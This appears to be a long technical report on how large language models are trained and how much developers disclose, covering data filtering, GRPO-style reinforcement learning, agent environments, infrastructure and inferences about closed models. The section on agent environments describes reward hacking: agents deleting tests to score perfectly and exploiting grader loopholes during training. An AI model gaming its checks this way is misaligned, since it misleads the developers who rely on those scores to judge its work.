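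Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so FineWeb finds near-duplicates with a shortcut called MinHash. Software computes 112 short fingerprints of each page from its five-word sequences. Any one fingerprint matches between two pages with probability J, the share of their combined sequences that appear in both. The software arranges the fingerprints in 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group. The chance of that is:

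P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

For pages with three quarters of their sequences in common, P is 77%. For pages with half in common, it is 5%.

Penedo's team first removed duplicates across the entire crawl, which barely helped. Removing them separately within each of the crawl's periodic snapshots gave better models, apparently because the global version had stripped the older snapshots of their good pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes removing duplicates across the whole pool and then deliberately repeating the best documents. The two teams used different filters, so a newcomer would probably have to try both approaches.

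To score pages for quality, Hugging Face had a large model grade roughly half a million of them for educational value. Hugging Face then trained a small classifier to predict those grades and ran it on the whole corpus. Keeping only the pages with high predicted grades left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

The next decision is how much of each source to use. The published method RegMix trains 512 tiny models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts the loss from the proportions, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. That mixture may require more mathematical data than anyone has collected, so the Olmo team used a version that accounts for the supply of each source.

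Small trial models have a drawback, which is that they score no better than chance on many mathematics and coding tests. For those tests, Ettinger and colleagues measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

This number can improve long before the model solves its first problem. The team used 25 small models and 70 open-weight ones to find out which tests are informative at each scale. It could then base its decisions on models with at most a billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens.

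Good text is scarce, and a model gains less each time it trains on the same text. Developers therefore use models to rewrite existing text or generate new text. In a test Moonshot published for Kimi K2, a model trained for ten passes over a set of original texts correctly answered 23.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Training once on each of ten different rewrites of those texts raised the score to 28.9%. Synthetic text makes up nearly half of K2-Horizon's corpus.

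Mid-training is a short stage at the end of pretraining that uses the best and most specialized data. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, questions and answers, instructions, and worked-out reasoning. The team tested candidate sources separately, then combined the promising ones and checked how well the resulting model responded to post-training. It trained the larger model twice on 100 billion tokens and merged the results. A final stage uses long documents, many of them scientific papers that the team had converted from PDF. The collection has 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens.

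Developers of larger models rarely say what any one kind of data contributes. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes an exception. Moonshot noticed that its model was getting better at breaking into software, and traced this to security material in the mid-training data and reinforcement-learning tasks. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in an internal hacking test, compared with 81.0% for the released version, which was trained without it. Most of the skill evidently came from general training on code. Moonshot published this comparison for safety reasons, and similar ones for mathematics or office work would be valuable to a competitor.

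### What fully open projects release

DeepSeek's V4 report has one page on data, while the Olmo team released the text itself. The release has pools of 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 2 trillion for mid-training and 640 billion for long documents, and the exact mixtures drawn from them. The team also released the deduplication software, the training code and logs, and saved model states from every stage. Anyone can check whether a given page was in the corpus, or restart training partway through with different data.

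Olmo is one of a small number of projects that have released their data, code and recipes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, lists earlier ones, including Pythia, Amber and SmolLM. Hugging Face followed SmolLM with SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and wrote a long training playbook about it in 2025. The playbook describes the team's mistakes. For example, after a trillion tokens the team found that the model was doing worse than it should, traced the problem to chips that had started from the same random numbers, and restarted training. Marin, a project led from Stanford, goes further and posts its experiments publicly as it plans and runs them, including the ones that fail.

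The results suggest that a public recipe can produce a good model of moderate size. Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, scored 78.1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 70.9 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size. But it scored 57.5 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with Qwen's 67.3. Ettinger and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and estimate that Olmo was trained on about a sixth as much data as Qwen.

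Olmo's scale is still far below that of frontier models. At six operations per parameter per token, training 32 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the compute used for DeepSeek-V4. The team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the larger one. Nobody has published a recipe this complete for a model the size of Kimi K3.

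The Olmo report also has an unusually honest account of cost. From the start of training to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, 56 days went by on a cluster of 1,024 chips. At $2 per chip-hour that is:

1,024 × 24 × 56 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

Pretraining, including mid-training and long documents, took about 47 of those days. Post-training took the other nine, partly because the team had to repeat each stage with different learning rates. The total leaves out the research that led to the recipe. Wan and colleagues' transparency index includes a fuller breakdown from IBM for its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Of about $10 million, IBM spent $4 million on processing data, $2 million on finding good settings, $2 million on post-training and $2 million on the final pretraining run. A newcomer who uses the public corpora can avoid much of the data-processing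 cost, but not the other costs.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

OpenAI's o1 drew wide attention to reinforcement learning on reasoning problems in 2024, and the basic method is now entirely public. It works on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests.

In each round, the model writes several answers to the same problem, with enough randomness that they differ. The checker gives each answer a reward, often 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. The updated model tries another batch of problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. This training doesn't require worked solutions, although in practice developers usually fine-tune the model on some first.

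To do this, the software needs to know what counts as better. Older methods trained a second network, often as large as the model, to predict the reward the model would get. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek dropped that network in 2024. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the answers to that problem. The result, Aᵢ, is called the advantage and applies to every token in answer i.

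If the model writes eight answers and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58, so a rare success has a strong effect. If six of the eight are right, each right answer gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need tasks of the right difficulty, and new ones as the model improves.

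GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the token adds this to the training objective:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the model gains from raising the probability of a token in a good answer from 10% to 12%, but raising it further gains nothing until the next batch. The original method also penalizes the model for drifting too far from where it started.

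Researchers soon published fixes for weaknesses in GRPO. Its upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2%, which discourages unusual ideas. Yu and colleagues at ByteDance raised the limit to 1.28 in their 2025 method DAPO, which also skips problems on which every answer gets the same reward. The same year, Liu and colleagues showed that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, and that dividing by an answer's length penalizes long wrong answers too little. Their version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba then replaced the probability ratio of each token with one for the whole answer. This ratio is steadier in mixture-of-experts models, where a small update can send a token to different experts and change its probability abruptly. Open-source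 libraries include working code for all three methods.

Developers have also described how they combine reinforcement learning with other steps. The Olmo team fine-tunes on worked examples, then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and only then uses checkable rewards. It found gains at each stage. *DeepSeek-V4* describes separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, each trained with fine-tuning and GRPO. To merge them, DeepSeek has a single student model write its own answers and trains it to reduce the reverse KL divergence:

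KL = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p is the student's probability for token x and q is the specialist teacher's. The sum is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability, so the student learns to avoid them. Because the student is trained on its own answers, the training also corrects the mistakes it makes itself.

Public experiments on these methods can be misleading because most start from open-weight models whose pretraining data only the developer has seen. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the test questions were in the mid-training data, meaningless rewards can raise scores as much as correct ones do. In that case, training may only be bringing out answers the model had already memorized. To rule this out, the team released a set of problems it had checked against Olmo's corpus.

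### The missing environments

A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer. Training an agent requires a whole working environment. *ClawGym II* (2026) defines an agent task as an instruction u plus an initial workspace W₀, which may hold files, a software repository or running services. The agent reads what is there, takes an action with a tool such as a command line or web search, sees the result and continues, which produces a trajectory:

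τ = (o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T)

Each o is an observation and each a is an action. A grader examines the environment's final state and assigns a reward to the whole attempt.

To create a training task such as fixing a bug, someone has to find a suitable repository, set it up so that thousands of copies can run at once, write an instruction, and write tests that accept every correct fix and reject everything else. Writing the tests is the hardest part. An agent that can edit the tests may get a perfect score by deleting them. During intensive training, agents find such loopholes and are rewarded for using them, so developers have to keep watching for them and repairing their graders.

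Building good training tasks and environments seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. DeepSeek introduced no new post-training algorithms for V4.1-Flash. It put nearly all its effort into software that generates tasks with reference solutions, builds environments, and filters the results for quality and difficulty. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to better data and environments. This is DeepSeek's own judgement, but the company has a record of inventing algorithms and so has little reason to understate their importance. The claim covers only post-training, and the model also had a new architecture and a longer pretraining run.

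Figures from the closed developers support the same conclusion. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's pretraining loss over time. OpenAI had published its own two weeks earlier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), compared the losses with an index that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the index. OpenAI's o3 has a slightly lower loss, 0.902, and scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137. Most of the difference in scores between GPT-4o and o3 must therefore have come after pretraining, though some of it reflects the extra computation that o1 and o3 use for each answer.

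Much less information is public about environments. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article, and Kaplan warned that a single flaw in a reward can make a model behave worse and chase scores. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro across "hundreds of task domains". These numbers are hard to compare because a domain can contain many environments, and an environment can contain one task or thousands. Neither company has published a list of its tasks, its graders, or a record of the loopholes it found and closed.

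They also say little about compute. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro received substantially more reinforcement learning than K3, but doesn't say how much. The Olmo team is again one of the few to give a figure. After the first release, it continued its best reinforcement-learning run for 21 days on 224 chips, which improved the model. The extension used about 113,000 chip-hours, or 8% of the total for the whole 56-day programme. Frontier developers may well use a much larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't work it out from their reports.

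*GLM-5* describes how Zhipu avoids leaving chips idle while training agents. Agents take very different amounts of time to finish their tasks, so much of the cluster would do nothing if every chip had to wait for the slowest attempt. Zhipu therefore lets the model keep learning while some attempts are still running. As a result, some attempts come from slightly outdated versions of the model, and the algorithm has to allow for this.

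Nathan Lambert, who works on Olmo, noted a general shortage of frontier-quality post-training recipes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), while writing mainly about adapting models to specialized work. A later post in his newsletter Interconnects, *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), gives a reason to expect the shortage to last. It argues that people who use coding agents at work supply the agents' developers with realistic tasks and feedback, which closed developers could use directly in training. A rival can imitate a published environment but can't easily get millions of customers. How much closed developers gain from this is unclear, since they don't publish that either.

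### Running the training

Infrastructure is a subject of its own because training a large model takes more memory than one chip has. Training with Adam usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs about 512 gigabytes before it has processed any text, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes.

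The main ways of dividing training among chips have been public for years. Data parallelism gives each group of chips different text, and Microsoft's ZeRO method of 2020 saves memory by splitting the optimizer state among those groups. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, from 2019, splits individual matrices across chips. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and expert parallelism does the same with the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. A large training run combines several of these methods, and the best combination depends on the model, the chips and the network between them.

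Kernels are small programs that carry out operations on a chip. FlashAttention, a kernel that Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes attention in blocks that fit into the chip's fastest memory. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, this avoids writing out a table of 67 million scores per head. DeepSeek has released DeepEP, a library that moves tokens between experts on different chips. Developers can serve a finished model with vLLM, an open-source system that divides the key-value cache into small pages so that little memory is wasted.

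Fully open projects show how well all this works together. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model processed 1,960 tokens per second on each chip. By the usual rule, that is:

6 × 32 billion × 1,960 ≈ 376 trillion operations per second

An H100's theoretical peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so utilization by this rule is 38%. Ettinger and colleagues report 41%, and the difference is probably the computation for attention, which the rule leaves out. A newcomer can compare its own training speed with these figures to check for problems.

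Developers outside the original company have also trained the largest open-weight models. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) adapted the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips, training all the parameters. Their paper, *SLAI T-Rex*, lists the optimizer settings, the division of work among the chips and the memory-saving methods. It also lists the settings that a later reinforcement-learning experiment would have to record to be repeatable, including the time limit for the solver and the number of attempts at repairing code. Zhipu did similar work to run GLM-5 on seven families of Chinese chips, from the kernels up to the serving software. Neither team could simply reuse code written for Nvidia's chips.

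Keeping a large run going is harder to learn from papers. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives the best-known public figures. Over 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. Even on a cluster a sixteenth of the size, Olmo's five-day reinforcement-learning run lost at least a day to instability. Public software can restart a run automatically, but it helps less with faults that don't stop the run, such as a chip that returns slightly wrong numbers or the repeated random numbers in SmolLM3. Finding these faults takes people who know what a healthy run looks like, and few companies publish enough of their logs for others to learn this.

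### Measuring disclosure

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a broader comparison. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people independently scored each company, agreeing on 89% of the yes-or-no questions, and the companies could then respond. The average score fell most of the way back to the 37 points of the first edition, in 2023.

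Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, a topic that covers its size, languages, subjects, availability and whether anyone could reproduce it. They earned 15% of the possible points, and eight of the 13 earned none. The next lowest topics were data on how people use the models, at 25%, and training compute, at 26%. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for everything that goes into building a model. IBM earned all 34, so a company can disclose these things, although IBM's models are far from the frontier and it may have less to lose.

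Only nine questions in the Foundation Model Transparency Index stayed the same after 2024, so individual cases are more informative than the average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Roughly half the companies described their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still lists the December 2025 edition as current, so the index covers no 2026 models.

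The evidence on whether companies are disclosing less about these methods is mixed. Moonshot published a technical report with K3 but announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026 with a launch post, in which Maier found nothing about changes to the architecture, training data or amount of compute. The weights later revealed the new attention layers, but not the training corpus or environments. However, a short announcement is fairly normal for an update to an existing model. DeepSeek described V4.1-Flash's training schedule more exactly than V4's. Two companies are too few to establish a trend, and K4 or the next full DeepSeek model will be a better test.

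Closed developers have begun to publish some measurements they used to keep private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes loss curves and a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. These figures help outsiders follow the pace of progress and give rivals a target, but they offer almost no help in reaching it.

| Component | Best public source | What is missing |
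|---|---|---|
| Filtering and deduplication | FineWeb; Ettinger and colleagues | The filters and thresholds behind frontier models |
| Data mixture | Olmo 3's released corpus | Proportions for the largest models, and the mixtures their developers rejected |
| Rewritten and synthetic text | Kimi K2; K2-Horizon | Most developers' prompts, quantities and quality checks |
| Mid-training | Ettinger and colleagues | What each kind of data contributes at large scale |
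| Reinforcement-learning algorithm | GRPO, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Alibaba's method, with code | Very little, apart from settings for the largest runs |
| Merging specialists | *DeepSeek-V4* | The specialists' training data and reward models |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Olmo 3's released problem sets | Harder problems that still challenge frontier models |
| Agent environments | *ClawGym II* for the basic structure | Frontier developers' tasks and graders, and comparable counts |
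| Reward fixes | Scattered examples | A record of loopholes and repairs |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | Ettinger and colleagues | Amounts for frontier models |
| Parallelism and kernels | Megatron-LM, ZeRO, FlashAttention; Li and colleagues | The best combination for a new model or cluster |
| Communication and serving | DeepEP; vLLM | Closed developers' own systems |
| Stability of large runs | Meta's Llama 3 report; SmolLM3 playbook | Detailed failure logs from current frontier runs |

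## What outsiders can learn about closed models

Most of the methods described so far come from Chinese developers and fully open projects. They are a guide to the strongest closed models only if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build theirs in a similar way. The best evidence for this comes from weights that closed developers have released themselves, because anyone can inspect them. Official statements are also fairly trustworthy but very short. Leaks and guesses based on price or speed are more detailed but often wrong. People with inside knowledge could answer the question best, but they can't say much and nobody can check what they say.

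### The parts of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger one has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites earlier published work for nearly every part of the architecture.

The models are mixture-of-experts Transformers, for which OpenAI cites Google papers from 2017 onwards. In the larger model, each of the 36 layers has 128 experts, and a router picks four for each token. An expert consists of three matrices of 2,880 by 2,880 numbers, so the experts contain

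3 × 2,880² × 128 × 36 ≈ 114.7 billion parameters

or 98% of the model. Two of the three matrices process the same input in parallel, and one result acts as a gate on the other. This arrangement, SwiGLU, comes from a 2020 paper by Noam Shazeer. OpenAI added a cap on extreme values and an extra connection, and calls its version "unconventional".

The attention layers alternate between covering the whole text and covering only the latest 128 tokens. Child and colleagues at OpenAI published this pattern in 2019, and GPT-3 already used it. Every layer uses ordinary grouped-query attention, with 64 heads sharing eight sets of keys and values. Rotary embeddings encode position, and YaRN, which Peng and colleagues published in 2023, adjusts the rotation angles so that the model can handle texts of up to 131,072 tokens. Each head also has a trained number in the softmax's denominator, as in the later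 DeepSeek-V4. OpenAI traces this to a blog post by Evan Miller and a paper by Xiao and colleagues, both from 2023. RMSNorm, FlashAttention and the four-bit format of the expert weights were also public.

In *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, Raschka saw nothing novel in gpt-oss's design at first glance and found it very close to Alibaba's Qwen3, released three months earlier. Compared with a Qwen3 model of similar size, gpt-oss-20b has half as many layers, wider vectors, and fewer but larger experts. Its attention layers also have bias terms, which Raschka had not seen since GPT-2 and which are generally considered redundant.

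OpenAI discloses far less about the training. The model card describes the data as "trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and mentions filters for hazardous biological material. It doesn't give the data's sources or proportions, the optimizer, the learning rate, the batch size or the method for balancing the experts. For post-training, OpenAI used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind o3, on problems from "coding, math, science, and more", but the card omits the algorithm, the rewards and the number of tasks. Interconnects' *gpt-oss* notes that OpenAI also didn't release the base models, the versions before post-training. Outsiders therefore can't measure how much each stage contributed.

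The card does give the larger model's training time, 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, but this doesn't reveal the amount of text. At the roughly 40% utilization that the Olmo team achieved, that would be enough for

2.1 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.4 / (6 × 5.1 billion) ≈ 98 trillion tokens

The real number is probably much lower, because very sparse models tend to use chips less efficiently and, according to Raschka, the total includes reinforcement learning. Without knowing how large either effect is, an outsider can't say whether OpenAI used 10 trillion tokens or 50 trillion.

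The weights contain a few clues about the training data. OpenAI's models since GPT-4o share a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens from a list of about 200,000. The weights hold one vector for each token, and training changes the vectors of the tokens that occur. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), Lennart Finke measured the length of every vector in gpt-oss. About 936 were very short, which suggests that those tokens never occurred in training. Some of the longest non-English ones belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke then asked gpt-oss and the closed model GPT-5 to translate 50 Chinese tokens with long vectors, four times each. Both could translate some of them, so those phrases were probably in GPT-5's training text too. The phrases that the models knew also tended to have more search hits on GitHub, a site where programmers share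 code (the correlation was 0.45), but they may be more common everywhere.

A commenter objected that many things affect a vector's length, including whether the model uses the same matrix for input and output. The model card's parameter counts show that the matrices are separate, since together they have 1.16 billion parameters, twice 201,088 × 2,880. But the interpretation also depends on weight decay, a setting that shrinks unused parameters during training, which OpenAI hasn't published. Even if the interpretation is correct, finding a few phrases in the corpus reveals little about the data mixture.

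### Whether OpenAI held back its best methods

OpenAI could have left its most valuable methods out of gpt-oss because it was about to give the model away. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* quotes an exchange from the week of the release. Dimitri von Rütte called gpt-oss probably the most standard mixture-of-experts Transformer ever. David Holz, the head of the image-generation company Midjourney, then asked whether OpenAI had kept the design simple on purpose or really shipped products like this. Von Rütte had wondered the same thing. He found it "hard to believe that this is all there is", but thought that much of the model's quality probably came from the training procedure and the data.

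OpenAI denies holding back techniques from its gpt-oss models. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says they were trained using "our most advanced pre-training and post-training techniques", with a post-training process similar to o4-mini's. It also uses the weaker phrase "techniques informed by" OpenAI's most advanced internal models, which would be true even if OpenAI had left something out.

Releasing weights exposes a model's architecture but very little of its training. A company with a secret architecture would have good reason to leave it out of its open model, while a company with secret data or reinforcement learning methods could use them with little risk of revealing them. The plain design of gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence about GPT-5's architecture. gpt-oss also lacks multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had published more than a year earlier, so OpenAI evidently wasn't trying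 to use every good idea available.

The release is much better evidence that OpenAI had valuable training methods. In OpenAI's own tests, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 91.7% on AIME 2025 without tools. Olmo 3.1 Think, whose recipe is entirely public, scored 78.1% with about 50% more parameters. OpenAI's figures imply that the smaller gpt-oss model took a little over 210,000 chip-hours to train, about a seventh of what Olmo took. The architecture of gpt-oss is public, so a hidden architecture can't explain these differences.

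The comparison is imperfect because each developer ran its own tests and a sparse model needs less computation per token. Mathematics also suits gpt-oss particularly well, and Raschka noted that the model seemed rather prone to making things up. OpenAI may have trained it partly on the outputs of stronger models, which would be an advantage of already having those models. Even so, most of the gap probably comes from data and post-training, which OpenAI didn't describe.

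### Retired flagships and smaller relatives

There is less reason to suspect xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of holding back in its open releases, because they are former products. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of 2024, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. The licence forbids using the model to train other large models. Grok 2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 268 billion parameters and eight experts, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*. That design was conventional even in 2024, when DeepSeek was already publishing models with far more experts, each of them narrower.

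So at least one closed developer was selling a flagship model with an ordinary published type of architecture. But this evidence arrives late. Musk promised to open-source Grok 3 within about six months, and TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he repeated the promise in February 2026, a year after the model's launch. By then, outsiders could learn from a release only how xAI had built models a generation or more earlier.

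Google's open-weight Gemma models are current, but they are much smaller than its closed Gemini models. Google says it built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, according to 4o4-ai's *Gemma 4 byte for byte the most capable open models*. That could mean anything from a shared architecture to a shared data filter. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes the 26B version as having 128 routed experts per layer, with eight used for each token, plus one shared expert. Of its 30 layers, 25 attend only to nearby tokens and five attend to the whole text. The design is close to a combination of DeepSeek's arrangement of experts and a form of local attention that Google had published for earlier Gemma models.

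Some parts of Gemma are less common. Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, describes small versions in which every layer has its own lookup table of token vectors, which adds parameters but hardly any computation. The 12B version feeds image patches and sound waves almost directly into the main network, whereas most models first process them with a separate encoder. Google may have developed these features for phones and laptops and never used them in Gemini. Gemma is also not just a smaller copy of Gemini, since the largest Gemma 4 model doesn't use Gemini's mixture-of-experts design.

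### What developers state officially

Google has disclosed more than other developers about the architecture of a closed frontier model, but still very little. Its reports on Gemini 1.5 in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025 describe the models as sparse mixture-of-experts Transformers. The later report adds that Google trains the smaller Gemini models by distillation from larger ones, keeping only part of the larger model's probabilities for each token to save storage. Google also says it spread the training over several groups of 8,960 of its own TPU v5p chips in different data centres. Google doesn't give the number of parameters, experts, layers or training tokens.

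These facts are probably reliable, since a false statement in an official report would be risky for Google and gain it almost nothing. They show that Gemini belongs to the same broad family as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, but they don't help a newcomer choose between eight experts and 896.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly publish system cards, long documents about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI built either model. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from 2025, is more than a hundred pages long, nearly all about safety tests. It lists broad kinds of training data (public web pages, licensed material, data from users who opted in, and synthetic text) but doesn't describe the architecture.

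### Leaks, prices and speeds

Leaks fill some of these gaps, with mixed results. Before GPT-4 came out, a widely shared diagram gave it 100 trillion parameters, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, flatly rejected. In mid-2023 the programmer George Hotz described GPT-4 as eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. SemiAnalysis soon reported about 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 experts. The two accounts agree on the total but not on the structure, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. Nvidia later used a "GPT-MoE-1.8T" model in its presentations, which many people took as confirmation, but Nvidia may have taken the figure from the same reports.

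Errors of this kind can enter the scientific literature. In October 2023 a paper by Microsoft researchers listed the model behind ChatGPT as having 20 billion parameters. Many readers treated the number as a leak because Microsoft was OpenAI's closest partner. The researchers withdrew the paper, explaining that they had taken the figure from a news article and had no direct knowledge of it.

Leaks from actual model files have been more accurate. A few days before the release of gpt-oss, reports correctly described the larger model as having 36 layers and 128 experts, with four active.

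Price is a poor guide to a model's size. When gpt-oss came out, OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini. Interconnects estimated that the larger gpt-oss model, which nearly matches o4-mini on reasoning tests, would cost at least ten times less to serve. Outsiders couldn't tell from the price whether o4-mini was a much bigger model or OpenAI had a large profit margin.

Speed seems more promising because it has a physical limit. To generate a token, chips have to read every active parameter from memory. For one user of gpt-oss-120b, the amount is about 5 gigabytes:

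- active experts: 3.6 billion parameters at 4.25 bits, or 1.9 gigabytes
- attention: 0.96 billion at 16 bits, or 1.9 gigabytes
- output matrix: 0.58 billion at 16 bits, or 1.2 gigabytes

An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most about 670 tokens per second when running this model for a single user. Estimating the model's size from its speed is much harder. Someone who observed 670 tokens per second and assumed 16-bit weights on a single chip would estimate 2.5 billion active parameters. With eight-bit weights spread over eight chips, the estimate would be 40 billion. It would also change if a module drafted several tokens at once or the server handled many users together. The observer couldn't work out the total of 117 billion parameters from any of these estimates, because the inactive experts don't affect the speed.

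Researchers did manage to recover a few exact dimensions of closed models from outside in 2024.

### Accounts from people with inside knowledge

Employees of the closed developers know the answers but have promised not to reveal them. They can still say roughly how much there is to know. In a 2026 online discussion, an AI safety researcher who works outside the companies but often talks to their staff estimated that seeing one company's private information now would be about as useful as seeing everything that would be public or widely rumoured two and a half months later. The median answer from company employees the researcher had asked was similar.

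The main argument for such a low figure was that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data, which would be surprising if the closed developers had many important secrets. The researcher could name only a few big past secrets, including DeepMind's scaling laws before their publication and reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning. OpenAI had the latter in some form by November 2023 but didn't show it to the public until it released o1 in September 2024. That lag of about ten months shows that a single secret can last much longer than the average. The researcher also thought that few secrets were widely known within the leading companies but unknown outside them. If so, an employee would know their own company's methods but not its rivals'.

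Other points in the same discussion suggest that more is hidden. Employees know much more than outsiders do about alignment training, which shapes a model's values and character, and about how developers combine it with reinforcement learning for other skills. Some had moderately changed their views on AI risk because of what they learned inside, although others said it made little difference. Open-weight developers probably also distill closed models, in which case their scores overstate how good their own methods are. One participant argued that access to information is only part of employees' advantage, because they also build tacit knowledge by running experiments and questioning colleagues who have run others.

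The two-and-a-half-month figure measures how useful the information would be to someone trying to make AI safer. The researcher regarded data mixtures and training settings as mostly unimportant for that purpose, but a rival developer would want exactly those details. The answers came from employees willing to talk to an outside safety researcher, not from a systematic survey. They are reasonable evidence that the companies aren't hiding a completely different kind of AI, but much weaker evidence about how long a competitor would need to rebuild a particular model.

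### OpenMythos, a model assembled from papers

In April 2026 the programmer Kye Gomez tried to rebuild the architecture of Claude Mythos, a closed model, from public research. Anthropic had published test results for Mythos but no technical paper, as TechBriefly noted in *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026). Gomez's *OpenMythos* (2026) is working code based on the guess that Mythos is a recurrent-depth Transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. According to its disclaimer, the project rests on public research and speculation and has no connection to Anthropic.

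The model has a few ordinary layers at the start, a block that repeats, and a few more ordinary layers at the end. Each repetition updates the vector h for every token:

hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + Transformer(hₜ, e)

Here e is the output of the opening layers. The model adds it again each time so that information about the original text isn't lost. A and B are trained.

Such loops are hard to train because small effects multiply. If A doubles the vector each time, 16 repetitions can enlarge it 65,536 times. Gomez took the solution from Parcae, a 2026 paper by Prairie and colleagues, which computes each entry of A as

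a = exp(−exp(x))

and lets training adjust only x. The inner exponential is always positive, so a always stays between 0 and 1. Old content then fades instead of growing.

Nearly everything else comes from published work. The code offers either DeepSeek's latent attention or grouped-query attention, along with DeepSeek's narrow and shared experts. The rule for stopping the loop early comes from the 2018 Universal Transformer, and the small adjustments that let each repetition behave slightly differently come from a 2024 paper by Bae and colleagues. The tokenizer comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the training text is the educational subset of Hugging Face's FineWeb.

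Gomez could combine all this quickly because the architecture papers are so complete, but the result is a design without trained weights. OpenMythos has configurations of up to a trillion parameters, yet its package on Python's public software library is only about 42 kilobytes, far too small to contain weights. Its training script is set up to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, which by the usual rule takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even if 16 repetitions multiplied that by 16, the total would be less than a thousandth of the compute behind DeepSeek-V4. The script also covers only pretraining and omits the stage that probably matters most to Mythos's abilities as an agent.

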